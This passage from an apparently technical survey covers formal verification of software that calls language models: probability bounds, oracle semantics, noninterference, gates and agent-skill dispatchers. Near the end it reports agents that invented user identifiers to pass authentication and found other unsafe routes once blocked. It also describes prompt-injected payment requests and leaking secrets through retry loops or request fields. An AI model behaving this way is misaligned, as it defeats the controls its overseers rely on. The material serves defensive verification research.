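**Access to the token probabilities.** All of these methods read the model's probabilities at thousands of chosen prefixes. Anyone can read them from an open model, and developers can read them from their own models, but customers who use a model only through a commercial interface generally cannot. The probabilities must also be the ones used to sample the actual outputs, and any errors in them carry over into the bounds. They can vary slightly even on fixed hardware. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a run with identical settings, between 3 and 6 of 300 verdicts changed, which they attribute to small variations in the probabilities their serving software returned.

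**The deployed decoder.** Besides the raw distribution used for BEAVER's main results, the team verified the distributions that other decoders produce for Qwen3-4B.

| Decoder | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 103 / 53 / 144 | 52 / 144 / 104 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 / 189 / 9 | 45 / 234 / 21 |
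| Greedy | 85 / 215 / 0 | 31 / 269 / 0 |

Most of the change is from open to safe, because a sharper decoder puts its probability on fewer responses and leaves less of it unresolved. But some prompts that are risky under the raw distribution are not risky under greedy decoding, so a certificate for one decoder does not transfer to another. The narrower settings also took less compute to verify. On the code task, the setting in the middle row needed about a quarter as many forward passes as the one in the first row.

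**A length limit, or a rule for unfinished runs.** BEAVER treats a response that reaches the length limit as complete. The effect depends on the requirement. Under the five-turn limit, 1% of the assistant's runs stop on a RETRY. These runs can count as acceptable for "no DELETE", which then has a probability of 0.998, but they fail "ends in ANSWER", which has a probability of 0.988. A limit can also cut off a response one token before a violation, so a certificate for 32 tokens does not cover a deployment that allows 2,000.

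BEAVER needs a reliable checker. In an earlier set of runs on 318 toxicity prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the score at which Detoxify classifies a text as toxic. BEAVER certified 243 prompts as risky for Llama-3.1-8B with a cut-off of 0.4, and 201 with a cut-off of 0.8. Each certificate is valid for its cut-off, but the calculation cannot show which cut-off matches what people would call toxic.

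## Treating the model's answers as an oracle supplied from outside

LLMChecker and BEAVER both need the model's token probabilities. A verifier can also reason about a program that calls a model without looking inside the model. It can treat the model's replies as a list that is fixed before the run starts and passed to the program as an ordinary argument. The program itself then makes no random choices. Given the list RETRY, RETRY, ANSWER, the assistant from the first section always retries twice and then answers.

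All the randomness now lies in the choice of list. The verifier can analyse the program as deterministic code and then assign a probability to each list. But a plain list is too rigid for most programs, because the next prompt usually depends on the model's earlier replies. The general form is a response oracle, a function fixed before the run that gives a reply for every call the program could make.

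### Burton's decisions and Kozen's distributions

The technique is decades older than language models. Designers of functional programming languages value referential transparency, the rule that an expression has the same value wherever it appears. The rule lets a compiler replace f(3) + f(3) with 2 × f(3). A function that flips a coin breaks the rule, because the two calls can return different values.

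Burton (1988), in *Nondeterminism with Referential Transparency in Functional Programming Languages*, kept the rule by passing the choices in as data, which he called pseudo-data. As HaskellWiki's *Burton-style nondeterminism* describes it, the extra argument is an infinite tree in which every node holds one decision and has two subtrees. A program uses the decision at a node to pick between two alternatives, and passes the left and right subtrees to different parts of itself so that each part has its own supply of decisions. With a tree t as an argument, f(3, t) + f(3, t) equals 2 × f(3, t). The calls f(3, left t) and f(3, right t) can return different values without breaking the rule, because their arguments differ.

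The machine fixes each decision when the program first uses it, so it never has to store the whole infinite tree. Burton wrote that the decisions "once fixed will never change". In his work, the decisions represent outside events, such as which of two messages arrives first, and have no probabilities.

For the probabilistic side, Garby and colleagues cite Dexter Kozen's *Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (1981) as one origin of a now classical correspondence between two ways of describing a random program, as deterministic code that reads from a random source and as a distribution over results. A small theoretical language by Kozen, Mardare, Panangaden, Scott and others makes the source explicit by giving every program an infinite sequence of coin tosses as an additional argument. *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*, an introduction that Kozen co-wrote, states the usual assumption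 that the source provides independent samples from a known distribution, which pseudorandom number generators satisfy only approximately.

### An answer book for a language model

The LLMbda calculus applies Burton's device to AI agents. Its only random operation is the one that requests the model's next reply. Garby and colleagues wrote a deterministic interpreter for the calculus in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can also check mathematical proofs. The interpreter takes a program, the conversation so far, a limit on the number of steps and a response oracle o. For model call i (counting from zero) with conversation c, it looks up the reply o(i, c), adds it to the conversation and continues.

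The oracle is like a pre-printed answer book with one entry for every pair of call number and conversation, of which a single run reads only a few. The entries are indexed by conversation because the model's probabilities depend on it, and by call number because the same conversation can come up more than once. For example, LLMbda's "fork" operation runs part of a program on a temporary copy of the conversation and then discards the copy, so two forks can send the model identical text. If the book were indexed by conversation alone, both forks would always get the same reply, and the assistant, which restarts from the same context after every RETRY, could never leave its loop.

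In a live run, the interpreter sends the conversation to a commercial model over the internet and uses the reply instead of looking one up in a book. Because call numbers never repeat within a run, the replies match the entries of some possible book, even if the model would answer the same conversation differently if asked again. A theorem about every book therefore covers the live run too. The proofs treat the network connection as one of the unknown functions the theorems cover, and the code that makes the connection remains unverified. A recording of the replies is enough to replay the program, but not the provider's own computation.

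### Two biased coins

Garby and colleagues illustrate the construction with a program that calls a model twice. The first call asks it to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3 and reply 1 for heads or 0 for tails. The second asks it to flip again, and the program adds the two replies. Suppose an idealised model follows these instructions exactly.

The first call reads entry A of the answer book. The second call reads entry B₁ if the first reply was 1, and a different entry, B₀, if it was 0, because the conversation now includes that reply. If every entry is an independent draw, there are four cases.

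| Reply in A | Entry read next | Reply there | Heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B₁ | 1 | 2 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| 1 | B₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 0 | B₀ | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| 0 | B₀ | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Each row describes a set of books that agree on two entries and may differ everywhere else. Entries that a run never reads don't affect the probability. In this program, the two runs with one head count as separate outcomes because their final conversations differ. If each flip happens inside a fork, the conversations disappear, the two middle rows merge, and the program returns 0, 1 or 2 with probability 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, respectively.

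The general theorem says that this always works. Write w(r | c) for the probability that the model replies r to conversation c. The program's probabilistic meaning, or denotation, gives each final state a probability: the sum, over all sequences of replies that lead there, of the product of the replies' probabilities. Let μ be the distribution over whole answer books in which every entry o(i, c) is an independent draw from w(· | c). Mathematicians call this a product measure. There are infinitely many entries, so nobody can multiply all their probabilities together, and the construction of μ starts instead from sets of books that fix finitely many entries, like the four rows above. For a program e and a final state v, the theorem is then

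⟦e⟧(v) = μ({o : the interpreter, running e with oracle o, ends in v})

Drawing a book at random and then running the deterministic interpreter gives exactly the distribution that the program denotes. The books that lead the assistant to delete files have a total probability of 1/601.

Replies can be dependent even when the entries are independent. A real model asked to flip a coin twice might be less likely to repeat its first reply. Suppose it returns heads the second time with probability 0.1 after a head and 0.4 after a tail. The entries B₁ and B₀ then have different distributions, and the program returns 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.42, 0.55 and 0.03. The second reply depends on the first because the first determines which entry the program reads next.

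### What the theorem assumes

The probabilities w(r | c) must sum to one for every conversation. A model with a nonzero chance of never finishing its reply, like the non-tight models in the first section, leaves some probability unassigned, so no distribution over books can match it. Limiting the reply's length removes this problem.

The actual replies must also follow w. The theorem cannot establish this, and the figure of 0.3 in the coin example is the probability requested in the prompt, which a given model may not match. Also, w depends only on the conversation. LLMbda has an operation that clears the conversation, and if a commercial service still retained information from earlier sessions after that, the formal model of the service would be wrong.

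Independence could fail if a provider stored replies and reused them for identical requests. Suppose two forks send the same coin-flip prompt to such a provider. The second reply copies the first, so the program returns 0 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3, and never returns 1. Each call on its own still gives heads 30% of the time, so a test of single calls would miss the fault.

The interpreter reads each entry at most once, because the call number increases with every call. Garby and colleagues use this fact to show that drawing replies during the run is equivalent to filling in the entire book beforehand. They also prove a more general version of the theorem that requires independence only between entries with different call numbers. Entries with the same call number but different conversations can be related in any way, since no single run reads both. The theorem therefore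 does not determine how the model's reply to one prompt relates to the reply it would have given to another.

### Every oracle, or a random one

Some claims about a program hold whatever answers the model gives. For example, with a limit of five turns, the assistant makes at most five calls. A verifier can prove this without using probabilities for the model's answers or assuming that such probabilities exist.

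"Never DELETE" is false on this reading, because some oracles contain DELETE. It can become true if the verifier excludes oracles with impossible replies. Garby and colleagues call an oracle compatible when every reply in it has probability above zero. They prove that every finished run of the interpreter with a compatible oracle is a run that the probabilistic rules allow, and that it has a single well-defined probability. With top-p sampling at p = 0.99, the assistant's decoder drops DELETE, so no compatible oracle contains it and "never DELETE" holds for every compatible oracle. The verifier still doesn't need exact probabilities, but it does need to know which replies have probability zero.

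Without a limit on turns, the assistant stops almost surely but not always, because some books have RETRY in every entry it reads. Proving that those books have a total probability of zero requires a distribution, or at least some information about one. Calculating the figure of 1/601 requires the exact probabilities.

LLMbda's main security theorem is about probabilities. It requires the model's replies to have some distribution given the conversation, but it holds for any such distribution.

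### Noninterference when runs may not finish

The theorem concerns noninterference, which the first section introduced as a requirement on pairs of inputs. An LLMbda program can label a value as secret or untrusted, and results computed from that value inherit the label. Ideally, changing a secret would not change the distribution of public results.

The interpreter's own enforcement undermines this ideal. In one of the paper's examples, a program tells the model to remember that x is false, then sends "Set x = true" only if a secret is true. That message would put information about the secret into a public conversation, so the interpreter stops the run with an error. If the secret is false, the run continues, so anyone who sees the program stop learns that the secret is true.

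Garby and colleagues therefore prove a termination-insensitive version, which lets a secret affect whether a run finishes but nothing else. In their semantics, a run that stops with an error contributes no final state, just like a run that goes on forever, so the probabilities of the final states can sum to less than one. Garby and colleagues treat the shortfall as the probability of nontermination.

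Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the distributions of visible results under two secrets. The definition requires them to be compatible, which here has a different meaning from the one used for oracles. Two distributions are compatible if some third distribution, with total probability at most one, is at least as large as both of them at every result. A simple test is to add up the larger of the two probabilities at each result. If the total is at most one, the distributions are compatible.

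Suppose that under one secret a program prints "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and under the other it prints "yes" with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. For each answer, the larger of its probabilities under the two secrets is 0.5. These sum to one, so the program passes. If the unfinished runs had gone on to print "no", the two cases would be identical. An earlier definition, which compared only the finished runs, was rejected as incorrect. It would fail this program because "yes" makes up half of the finished runs under the first secret and all of them under the second, even though the program's only fault is that it sometimes doesn't finish.

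Now suppose that one secret gives "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.3, while the other gives them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7. The larger probability for each answer is 0.6 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no". These sum to 1.3, which is more than 1, so the program fails. The two distributions would differ however the unfinished 10% was completed.

If both runs finish with probability one, compatible distributions have to be equal, so the definition rules out any leak, however small. In the first section, changing a secret raised the assistant's rate of deletion from 0.166% to 0.200%. The larger probabilities for deletion and for no deletion sum to about 1.0003, which exceeds 1, so the assistant fails the definition if an observer can see how its runs end.

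When some runs don't finish, the possible leak has a limit. Write Δ for half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, and d₁ and d₂ for the two probabilities of not finishing. Then

Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂)/2

In the example with 50% unfinished runs, d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 0.5, so the bound is 0.25, and Δ equals it. If 2% of runs failed to finish under either secret, Δ could not exceed 0.02. But Δ leaves out the unfinished runs. In the 50% example, an observer who waits for an hour and then gives up would get a result every time under one secret and half the time under the other.

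The bound also applies to one run at a time. Garby and colleagues argue that this makes CaMeL, another defence for AI agents, vulnerable. Its retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks secrets, so an attacker can make the agent repeat a run and learn one bit from each attempt. LLMbda programmers have to write retry loops in the language itself, where the labels apply.

The proof constructs the third distribution using a second set of rules for running programs. Whenever a computation's label rises above what the observer may see, these rules skip the computation and return an empty record. Under these rules, the program produces the same distribution for both secrets because it never uses the part that differs. Each visible result is at least as likely as under the original rules, because skipping a computation can only remove reasons to stop. Both original distributions therefore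 lie below the same third distribution, as the definition requires. The argument covers every LLMbda program, including those that run code the model wrote, and Lean has checked the proof.

Programs can also relabel untrusted data as trusted, which the paper calls endorsement. The paper proves that endorsement cannot expose secrets, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the relabelled data cannot influence trusted actions. The paper's model also places every data source inside the program, but real tools and websites are outside it.

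### Random bits in place of replies

Garby and colleagues name Zar as the closest earlier work. Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee presented it in *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning* (2023). Zar compiles a probabilistic program into a sampler, a deterministic routine that reads a stream of random bits. Zar's correctness theorem, checked in the proof assistant Coq, shows that if the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the sampler's results follow the distribution the source program specifies.

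Here is one way to make the coin with probability 0.3 out of fair bits. The sampler reads four bits as a number from 0 to 15. It returns heads for 0 to 2 and tails for 3 to 9, and reads four new bits for 10 to 15. The probability x of heads satisfies

x = 3/16 + (6/16)x, so x = 3/10

The result is exact, although every bit has probability 1/2. The sampler stops almost surely rather than always, because a stream of all ones would keep it reading forever. The value 3/10 also depends on the bits being fair and independent. If they are not, the proof is still correct but no longer applies.

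Zar verifies the sampler and makes its assumption about the bits, whereas LLMbda treats a whole reply as one draw and assumes that the draw has distribution w. A proof at Zar's level for a language model would have to cover the decoder and the calculation of the token probabilities, both of which LLMbda leaves to the provider. However, LLMbda's theorem applies to the interpreter that runs the programs, while Zar's users have to extract the sampler from Coq and run it with an unverified driver.

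### Adding noise to the scores

A verifier can also fix the randomness behind each token. The Gumbel-max method does this by adding a random number to every token's score and choosing the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the t that maximises log p(t) + Gₜ, where Gₜ = −log(−log uₜ)

Here p(t) is the token's probability, and each uₜ is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The values Gₜ then follow the Gumbel distribution, and each token wins with probability exactly p(t), by a standard theorem. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that once the noise is fixed, the whole text is a deterministic function of the model and the prompt.

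The method lets one ask what the model would have written for a different prompt if the noise had been the same. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two tokens, A and B, whose probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 in one case and 0.7 and 0.3 in another. If u_A = 0.5 and u_B = 0.6, the noise values are 0.37 and 0.67.

| | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
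|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.6, B 0.4 | −0.14 | −0.24 | A |
| A 0.7, B 0.3 | 0.01 | −0.53 | A |

The change raises A's total and lowers B's, so any noise that selects A in the first case also selects it in the second. This is an example of counterfactual stability, which means that the choice switches to another token only if that token's probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. With fresh noise, A would be chosen again only 70% of the time.

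Chatzi and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In their example, a model gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. If someone replaces "blue" with "purple" and the model continues with new noise, it may thank the user for asking. With the original noise, it says that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the first answer.

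The method saves the random number generator's state at every token and recreates the noise from it. Restarting from the same seed would put the generator at the wrong position, because the edited prompt already contains part of the answer. Saving the state also takes far less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

Truncation can remove the stability guarantee. Suppose the decoder keeps the two most probable tokens, and A, B and C have probabilities 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 for one prompt and 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35 for another. A becomes slightly more probable relative to B but drops out of the top two, so a run that chose A for the first prompt can switch to B for the second.

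The noise that produced an existing text is usually lost. Ravfogel and colleagues developed a way to draw noise that could have produced it. At each position, the procedure draws a total for the token that appears, draws lower totals for all the others, and subtracts the model's scores from these totals to get the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure can produce a different counterfactual.

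They used this to study edits to a model rather than to a prompt. One edit changed GPT2-XL's stored location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome. For 500 texts that began with the first words of random Wikipedia sentences, the edited model's versions differed from the originals by a length-normalised edit distance of roughly 10 to 15%. For 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model's versions placed it in Rome in 54.6% of cases and kept it in Paris in the rest.

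An unedited model with the same noise would reproduce each text exactly, so the differences on unrelated sentences are good evidence of side effects. The size of the differences is harder to interpret, because one changed token changes the context for every later token, and another sampler could have produced different counterfactuals from the same two models.

Shared noise can also preserve the number of the chosen option rather than its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene, the animal is a lion and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, although a cautious agent would choose something else. The paper's alternative classifies actions by meaning, such as cautious or courageous,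 and carries that class over to the new scene. It needs only samples from the model, and in the paper's tests it preserved meaning better than the token-level method.

### One distribution, several samplers

Many samplers besides Gumbel-max produce the right probabilities. The decoder in the first section laid the token probabilities end to end and drew a single number u. Suppose tokens A and B each have probability 0.5. When u is below 0.5, a sampler that puts A first returns A, and a sampler that puts B first returns B. Each returns A half the time, so no number of separate runs could tell them apart, but they always return opposite tokens when they share the same u.

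A single decoder can behave this way if it sorts its candidates by probability before drawing. Suppose A and B have probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 under one prompt, and 0.499 and 0.501 under another. The decoder sorts them as A, B for the first prompt and B, A for the second. Any u below 0.501 then produces A for the first prompt and B for the second, and any higher u produces the reverse.

| How the two runs get their randomness | A under first prompt | A under second prompt | Runs whose token changes |
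|---|---|---|---|
| Same u, fixed token order | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.2% |
| Same Gumbel noise | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.2% |
| Fresh random numbers for each prompt | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Same u, tokens sorted by probability | 50.1% | 49.9% | 100% |

The change of prompt lowers the rate of A by 0.2 percentage points in every row, but the share of individual runs that change ranges from almost none to all. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues both note that the output probabilities cannot determine the counterfactuals, and that one has to specify how the sampler works. Ravfogel and colleagues justify using Gumbel noise by its simplicity and by precedent in research on human decisions. These are good reasons to adopt it as a convention, but they don't show that a deployed decoder works the same way.

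The choice of sampler doesn't affect LLMbda's noninterference theorem, which compares two distributions and never pairs individual runs. It does matter for an auditor who changes the name in a job application, keeps the seed fixed and counts how many decisions change. If the decoder sorts its candidates, a large count could come from a difference of only 0.2 percentage points in the probability of acceptance. Comparing overall acceptance rates for the two names avoids this problem, but it can't show what would have happened to a particular applicant.

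## Replacing random choice with unrestricted choice

Some claims about a program hold for every answer book, whatever the probabilities of the model's replies. A verifier who doesn't know or doesn't trust the sampling distribution can work with these claims alone. For each context c, the verifier specifies a set A(c) of replies the model might give. At every call, the analysis allows any reply in the set and assigns no probabilities. Computer scientists call this demonic nondeterminism, because a proof must hold even if a malicious demon makes the choices. It is also called unrestricted choice, although each reply must still come from A(c).

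For the assistant, A(c) is {ANSWER, RETRY, DELETE} on every turn. The analysis covers every run with zero or more retries followed by an answer or a deletion, as well as the run that retries forever. It does not use the probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001.

### From every choice to every distribution

The method suits safety properties, such as "never DELETE", whose violations show up after finitely many steps and cannot be undone later. Claims such as "the run ends" are not safety properties, because no finite number of retries proves that an answer will never come. Proving such claims usually requires fairness assumptions.

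Suppose a safety property holds for every choice from the sets A(c). Then it holds with probability one under any distribution that produces only replies in those sets. The proof is short:

1. Take any finite run that violates the property, and suppose that its probability is above zero.
2. Every reply in that run then had a probability above zero when the model gave it, so every reply lies in the set A(c) for its context.
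3. The run is therefore one that unrestricted choice allows, which contradicts the assumption that no such run violates the property.
4. So every violating finite run has probability zero. There are only countably many finite runs, because each is a finite text, and countably many zeros add up to zero.

The argument depends only on whether each probability is zero or positive, and it does not assume that calls are independent. The distribution can therefore be biased, change from day to day or depend on everything that happened earlier. The provider can even reuse stored replies from one call to the next, as in the coin example. If tools return live data, the verifier also needs a set of possible results for each tool.

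The proof does not extend to requirements that compare runs. In the example of the two secrets, the assistant can take the same three actions under either secret, so the sets of possible runs are identical. An observer can still tell the secrets apart by how often the assistant retries.

### What a failed proof means

A failed proof is much less informative than a successful one. "Never DELETE" fails for the assistant no matter how unlikely a deletion is. If the verifier made A(c) larger than the model's real support, the violating run may even be impossible. To find out how likely the violation is, one has to go back to bounds on probabilities, and Wadhwa and colleagues stress that these bounds must include outputs that sampling rarely produces.

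This is a serious limitation for claims about raw text. Without truncation, softmax leaves every string within the length limit possible, so A(c) must contain the whole vocabulary at every step. The claims "the model never prints this password", "the model never writes insecure code" and "the model never insults the user" are therefore false for both a carefully trained model and one with random weights, and the analysis can't distinguish the two. Almost the only true claims are those that hold for every possible string, such as the length limit itself.

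A verifier can respond by shrinking the set of replies, or by proving properties of the code around the model instead of the model's text.

### Making the set smaller

Top-p truncation at 0.99 removes DELETE from the assistant's options, as the first section showed. But the remaining options depend on the model's probabilities in each context. To state A(c) for every context that can arise, the verifier would have to compute those probabilities, which unrestricted choice was supposed to avoid.

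In grammar-constrained decoding, the set of permitted outputs doesn't depend on the model. The developer defines this set in a formal description called a grammar. At each step, software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity. Softmax then gives those other tokens a probability of exactly zero, and the decoder samples from the rest.

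If the grammar permits only ANSWER and RETRY, no run outputs DELETE, with this model or any replacement. The mask also rescales the remaining probabilities. If the model assigned 0.9 to DELETE, 0.06 to ANSWER and 0.04 to RETRY, the masked decoder would choose ANSWER 60% of the time and RETRY 40% of the time. The proof guarantees that the output is one of these two, but it is no evidence that an output to which the model assigned such a low probability is a good one.

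A grammar also controls form more easily than meaning. Suppose ANSWER comes with a free-text message to the user. The grammar has to allow almost any string there, and if another program reads the message and runs any commands in it, DELETE is possible again.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes Agent-C, a system that constrains decoding with rules about the order of actions, such as logging in before reading an account. Agent-C translates the rules into logic and uses a constraint solver to check the output against them as the model generates tokens. Compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's score for useful task completion also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%. The survey attributes this increase to Agent-C replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one instead of only blocking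 it. The survey claims 100% compliance only for closed domains, where the developer can list the relevant actions in advance.

### Checking actions outside the model

A gate is ordinary code that receives each action the model proposes and passes it on only if it belongs to a permitted set D:

gate(a) = a if a is in D, and "denied" otherwise

With a gate, the verifier can prove "the files are never deleted" instead of "the model never writes DELETE". If D excludes DELETE, then any proposed action is either in D, and so isn't DELETE, or is denied by the gate. The proof holds whatever the model writes, so A(c) can contain every string, and softmax can give every string a positive probability. The proof assumes that the model can reach the files only through the gate.

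The same approach works for systems with several models. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) concerns agents that can interfere with each other when they read and write shared data. The paper describes each model call as deterministic, for simplicity, but its machine-checked safety theorems never use that assumption. They allow an agent to write any value, so they also cover a model that writes something different each time it reads the same data. They give no information about how often interference would occur.

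### Agent skills and a hostile model

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies the idea to skills, which are packages that teach an AI agent a task. A skill contains written instructions, often some scripts, and a manifest that lists the capabilities the skill needs, such as reading files or contacting certain websites. Metere treats the model as an adversary that can request any action, and leaves its training and sampling out of the analysis. The analysis avoids probabilities partly because companies that keep their models closed don't reveal those probabilities.

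The central theorem is about a dispatcher, a gate whose permitted set is the manifest. By this theorem, if the dispatcher's code passes a suitable type check, no request for an undeclared capability reaches the functions that act on the machine, whatever the model does. For example, hidden text on a web page might cause the model to request a payment. If the skill declared only web search, the dispatcher blocks that request.

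The dispatcher can't monitor what a permitted script does after it starts. Metere therefore adds a static analysis, which reads each script without running it and computes a set of effects that includes all the real ones and possibly others. Functions that execute text as code, such as Python's `eval`, count as having every possible effect. In Metere's example, a skill for summarising web pages declared two capabilities, and the analysis found that its script also wrote to a cache.

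A third check looks for a sequence of requests that would change something without a matching approval in the audit log. It treats all undeclared requests as one extra option, so d declared capabilities and K requests give (d + 1)ᴷ sequences. Ten capabilities and eight requests give about 2.1 × 10⁸, which a computer can check one by one. The web-page skill, with three capabilities after the correction and a limit of 100 requests, gives 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Metere reports settling this case with a constraint solver, which can rule out many sequences at once. The published code defaults to a plain enumerator, which could not finish a search of that size.

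The theorem about the dispatcher is convincing given its assumptions, but Metere only sketches the proofs, and two of the broader claims go too far. Under Metere's definition, even a denied request for an undeclared capability violates "capability containment". A hostile model can make such a request at any time, so no gate could guarantee containment in this sense. The argument supports only the narrower claim that requests for undeclared capabilities have no effect.

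The other claim is that a hostile model can leak at most log₂(d + 1) bits per request, which is two bits for three capabilities. This bound counts only the name of the requested capability and ignores the details of the request. For example, a permitted web request includes an address, where the model could write a long secret.

The published code also differs from what the theorems assume. It replaces the type check with a run-time test, which does the same job if every request passes through it, and the static analyser with scanners that search for text patterns. The theorem about scripts requires an analyser that never misses an effect, and the 53 software tests that Metere reports passing can't establish that the scanners meet this requirement.

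Even a perfect implementation would depend on assumptions. Metere lists some of them: that the analysis tools and the runtime are correct, that no path bypasses the dispatcher, and that the human operator, who could be tricked into approving a request, judges well. The model can also reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message, which requires no capability. The manifest may also permit too much. For example, a skill that declares file deletion can delete the wrong file without violating the manifest.

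### AgentVerify and recorded runs

*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint, describes an agent as a finite-state machine, a system with a fixed list of states and permitted moves between them. The test agent has about 120 states, such as "awaiting a human". Where the model decides the next move, the machine allows several, with no probabilities assigned. The requirements come from 23 templates in linear temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events in a run. One template requires human approval before a high-risk tool call, and another forbids sending an email after deleting something. A check of the whole machine would cover every choice the model could make.

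In the reported experiment, AgentVerify instead checked recordings of an agent built on GPT-4-turbo working through 15 invented scenarios. Each recording contains only one run, in which the model has already made all its choices. The experiment measures how well the templates detect violations that have happened, and provides no evidence about runs that might have gone differently.

AgentVerify scored 86.67% at this task. A simpler method, which checks fixed conditions before and after each action, scored 80%. There were only 15 scenarios, so a single one could account for the gap, and the paper's statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.43). A lighter version of AgentVerify that monitors the agent during the run scored 6.67%, because many violations stretched over more steps than it could track.

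Dantas and colleagues classify AgentVerify as a pre-execution check, which fits the design but not the experiment. They rate the study at high risk of bias. Users also have to trust the templates and the handwritten mapping from real events to the machine's states. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary to a manager. An agent that does exactly this breaks the rule about deletion and email.

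AgentProof, another system in the survey, comes closer to checking every choice. It extracts a graph of an agent's workflow and checks the paths through it before the agent runs. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy on human approval. The method needs a workflow fixed in advance, but many agents plan as they go.

Errors in the specification can undermine any of these proofs. On one benchmark that the survey cites, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were syntactically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. A verifier that starts from a wrong translation can produce a valid proof and still give false assurance.

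Preventing bad actions doesn't make an agent useful, since a gate that denies everything satisfies every prohibition. In a study of customer-service tasks described by Dantas and colleagues, enforcement blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication and found other unsafe routes when the first was closed. This is only one study, but it shows the value of considering every choice. A proof has to deal with any route that violates the stated property, including those that the writer of a list of blocked actions didn't think of.

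### Choices made in the program's favour

So far, the chooser has been an opponent, so one bad option was enough to make a proof fail. Programmers also use choice in the opposite sense, called angelic nondeterminism, where one good option is enough for success.

Laurent and Platzer (2025), in *A Modular Foundation for Building LLM-Enabled Software*, use unrestricted choice in what they call oracular programming. The programmer writes a strategy, a program with choice points that a language model will fill in. The strategy defines a tree in which each answer opens a branch. A branch fails if it breaks one of the program's conditions and succeeds if it produces a result that meets them all. A separate component, the policy, specifies how to search the tree, for example by following one branch to its end before trying another, and how much to spend on model calls.

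In the simplest example, the task is to generate a program that meets a specification. The model proposes a program and then a proof that it is correct, and an ordinary proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Whatever choices the model makes, every success in the tree is guaranteed to be a program with an accepted proof. The search is needed only to find a success, and one good pair of answers is enough.

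A real search can only approximate a helpful chooser. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.6, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 0.936. If the only successful branch has probability 10⁻³⁰, no practical search is likely to find it, even though it exists in the tree. The search must also be able to discard bad branches, which is possible for a faulty proof but not for a deletion that the assistant carried out while exploring.

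### Markov decision processes

Many systems contain some choices with known probabilities and others without. A Markov decision process, or MDP, represents both. It has a set of states and, in each state, a set of available actions. Choosing action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, a more general sense of the word than Laurent and Platzer's. Fixing a policy removes the free choices, so the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain like those in the section on known probabilities.

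Without a fixed policy, a model checker computes the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy can achieve. Suppose the assistant reads a web page before each turn, and an outsider chooses between two pages. After the first, the assistant has its usual probabilities. After the second, it answers with probability 0.5, retries with probability 0.45 and deletes with probability 0.05. The highest probability x of an eventual deletion satisfies

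x = max(0.001 + 0.399x, 0.05 + 0.45x)

The outsider maximizes the chance of deletion by always showing the second page, which gives x = 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1%. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the original 0.17%. The chance of deletion stays between these two figures however the outsider picks the pages, whether at random or by a plan that depends on earlier turns.

In this example the model supplies the probabilities and the environment makes the choices. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), by the team that also built LLMChecker, reverses these roles. The language model chooses the actions in three simple games whose random events have known probabilities. Its policies are memoryless, meaning that each choice depends only on the present state of the game.

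The tool describes the current state to the model in a prompt, converts the reply into an action and adds every state that could follow. It repeats this for each new state, so it prompts the model only in states that the model's own choices can lead to. Storm then calculates the exact probability of failure in the resulting chain. Failure means running out of fuel in the taxi game, falling through a hole in the ice in Frozen Lake, and going bankrupt in the stock market game. The last row is for policies trained by trial and error on each game.

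| Policy | Out of fuel | Into the water | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained by trial and error | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

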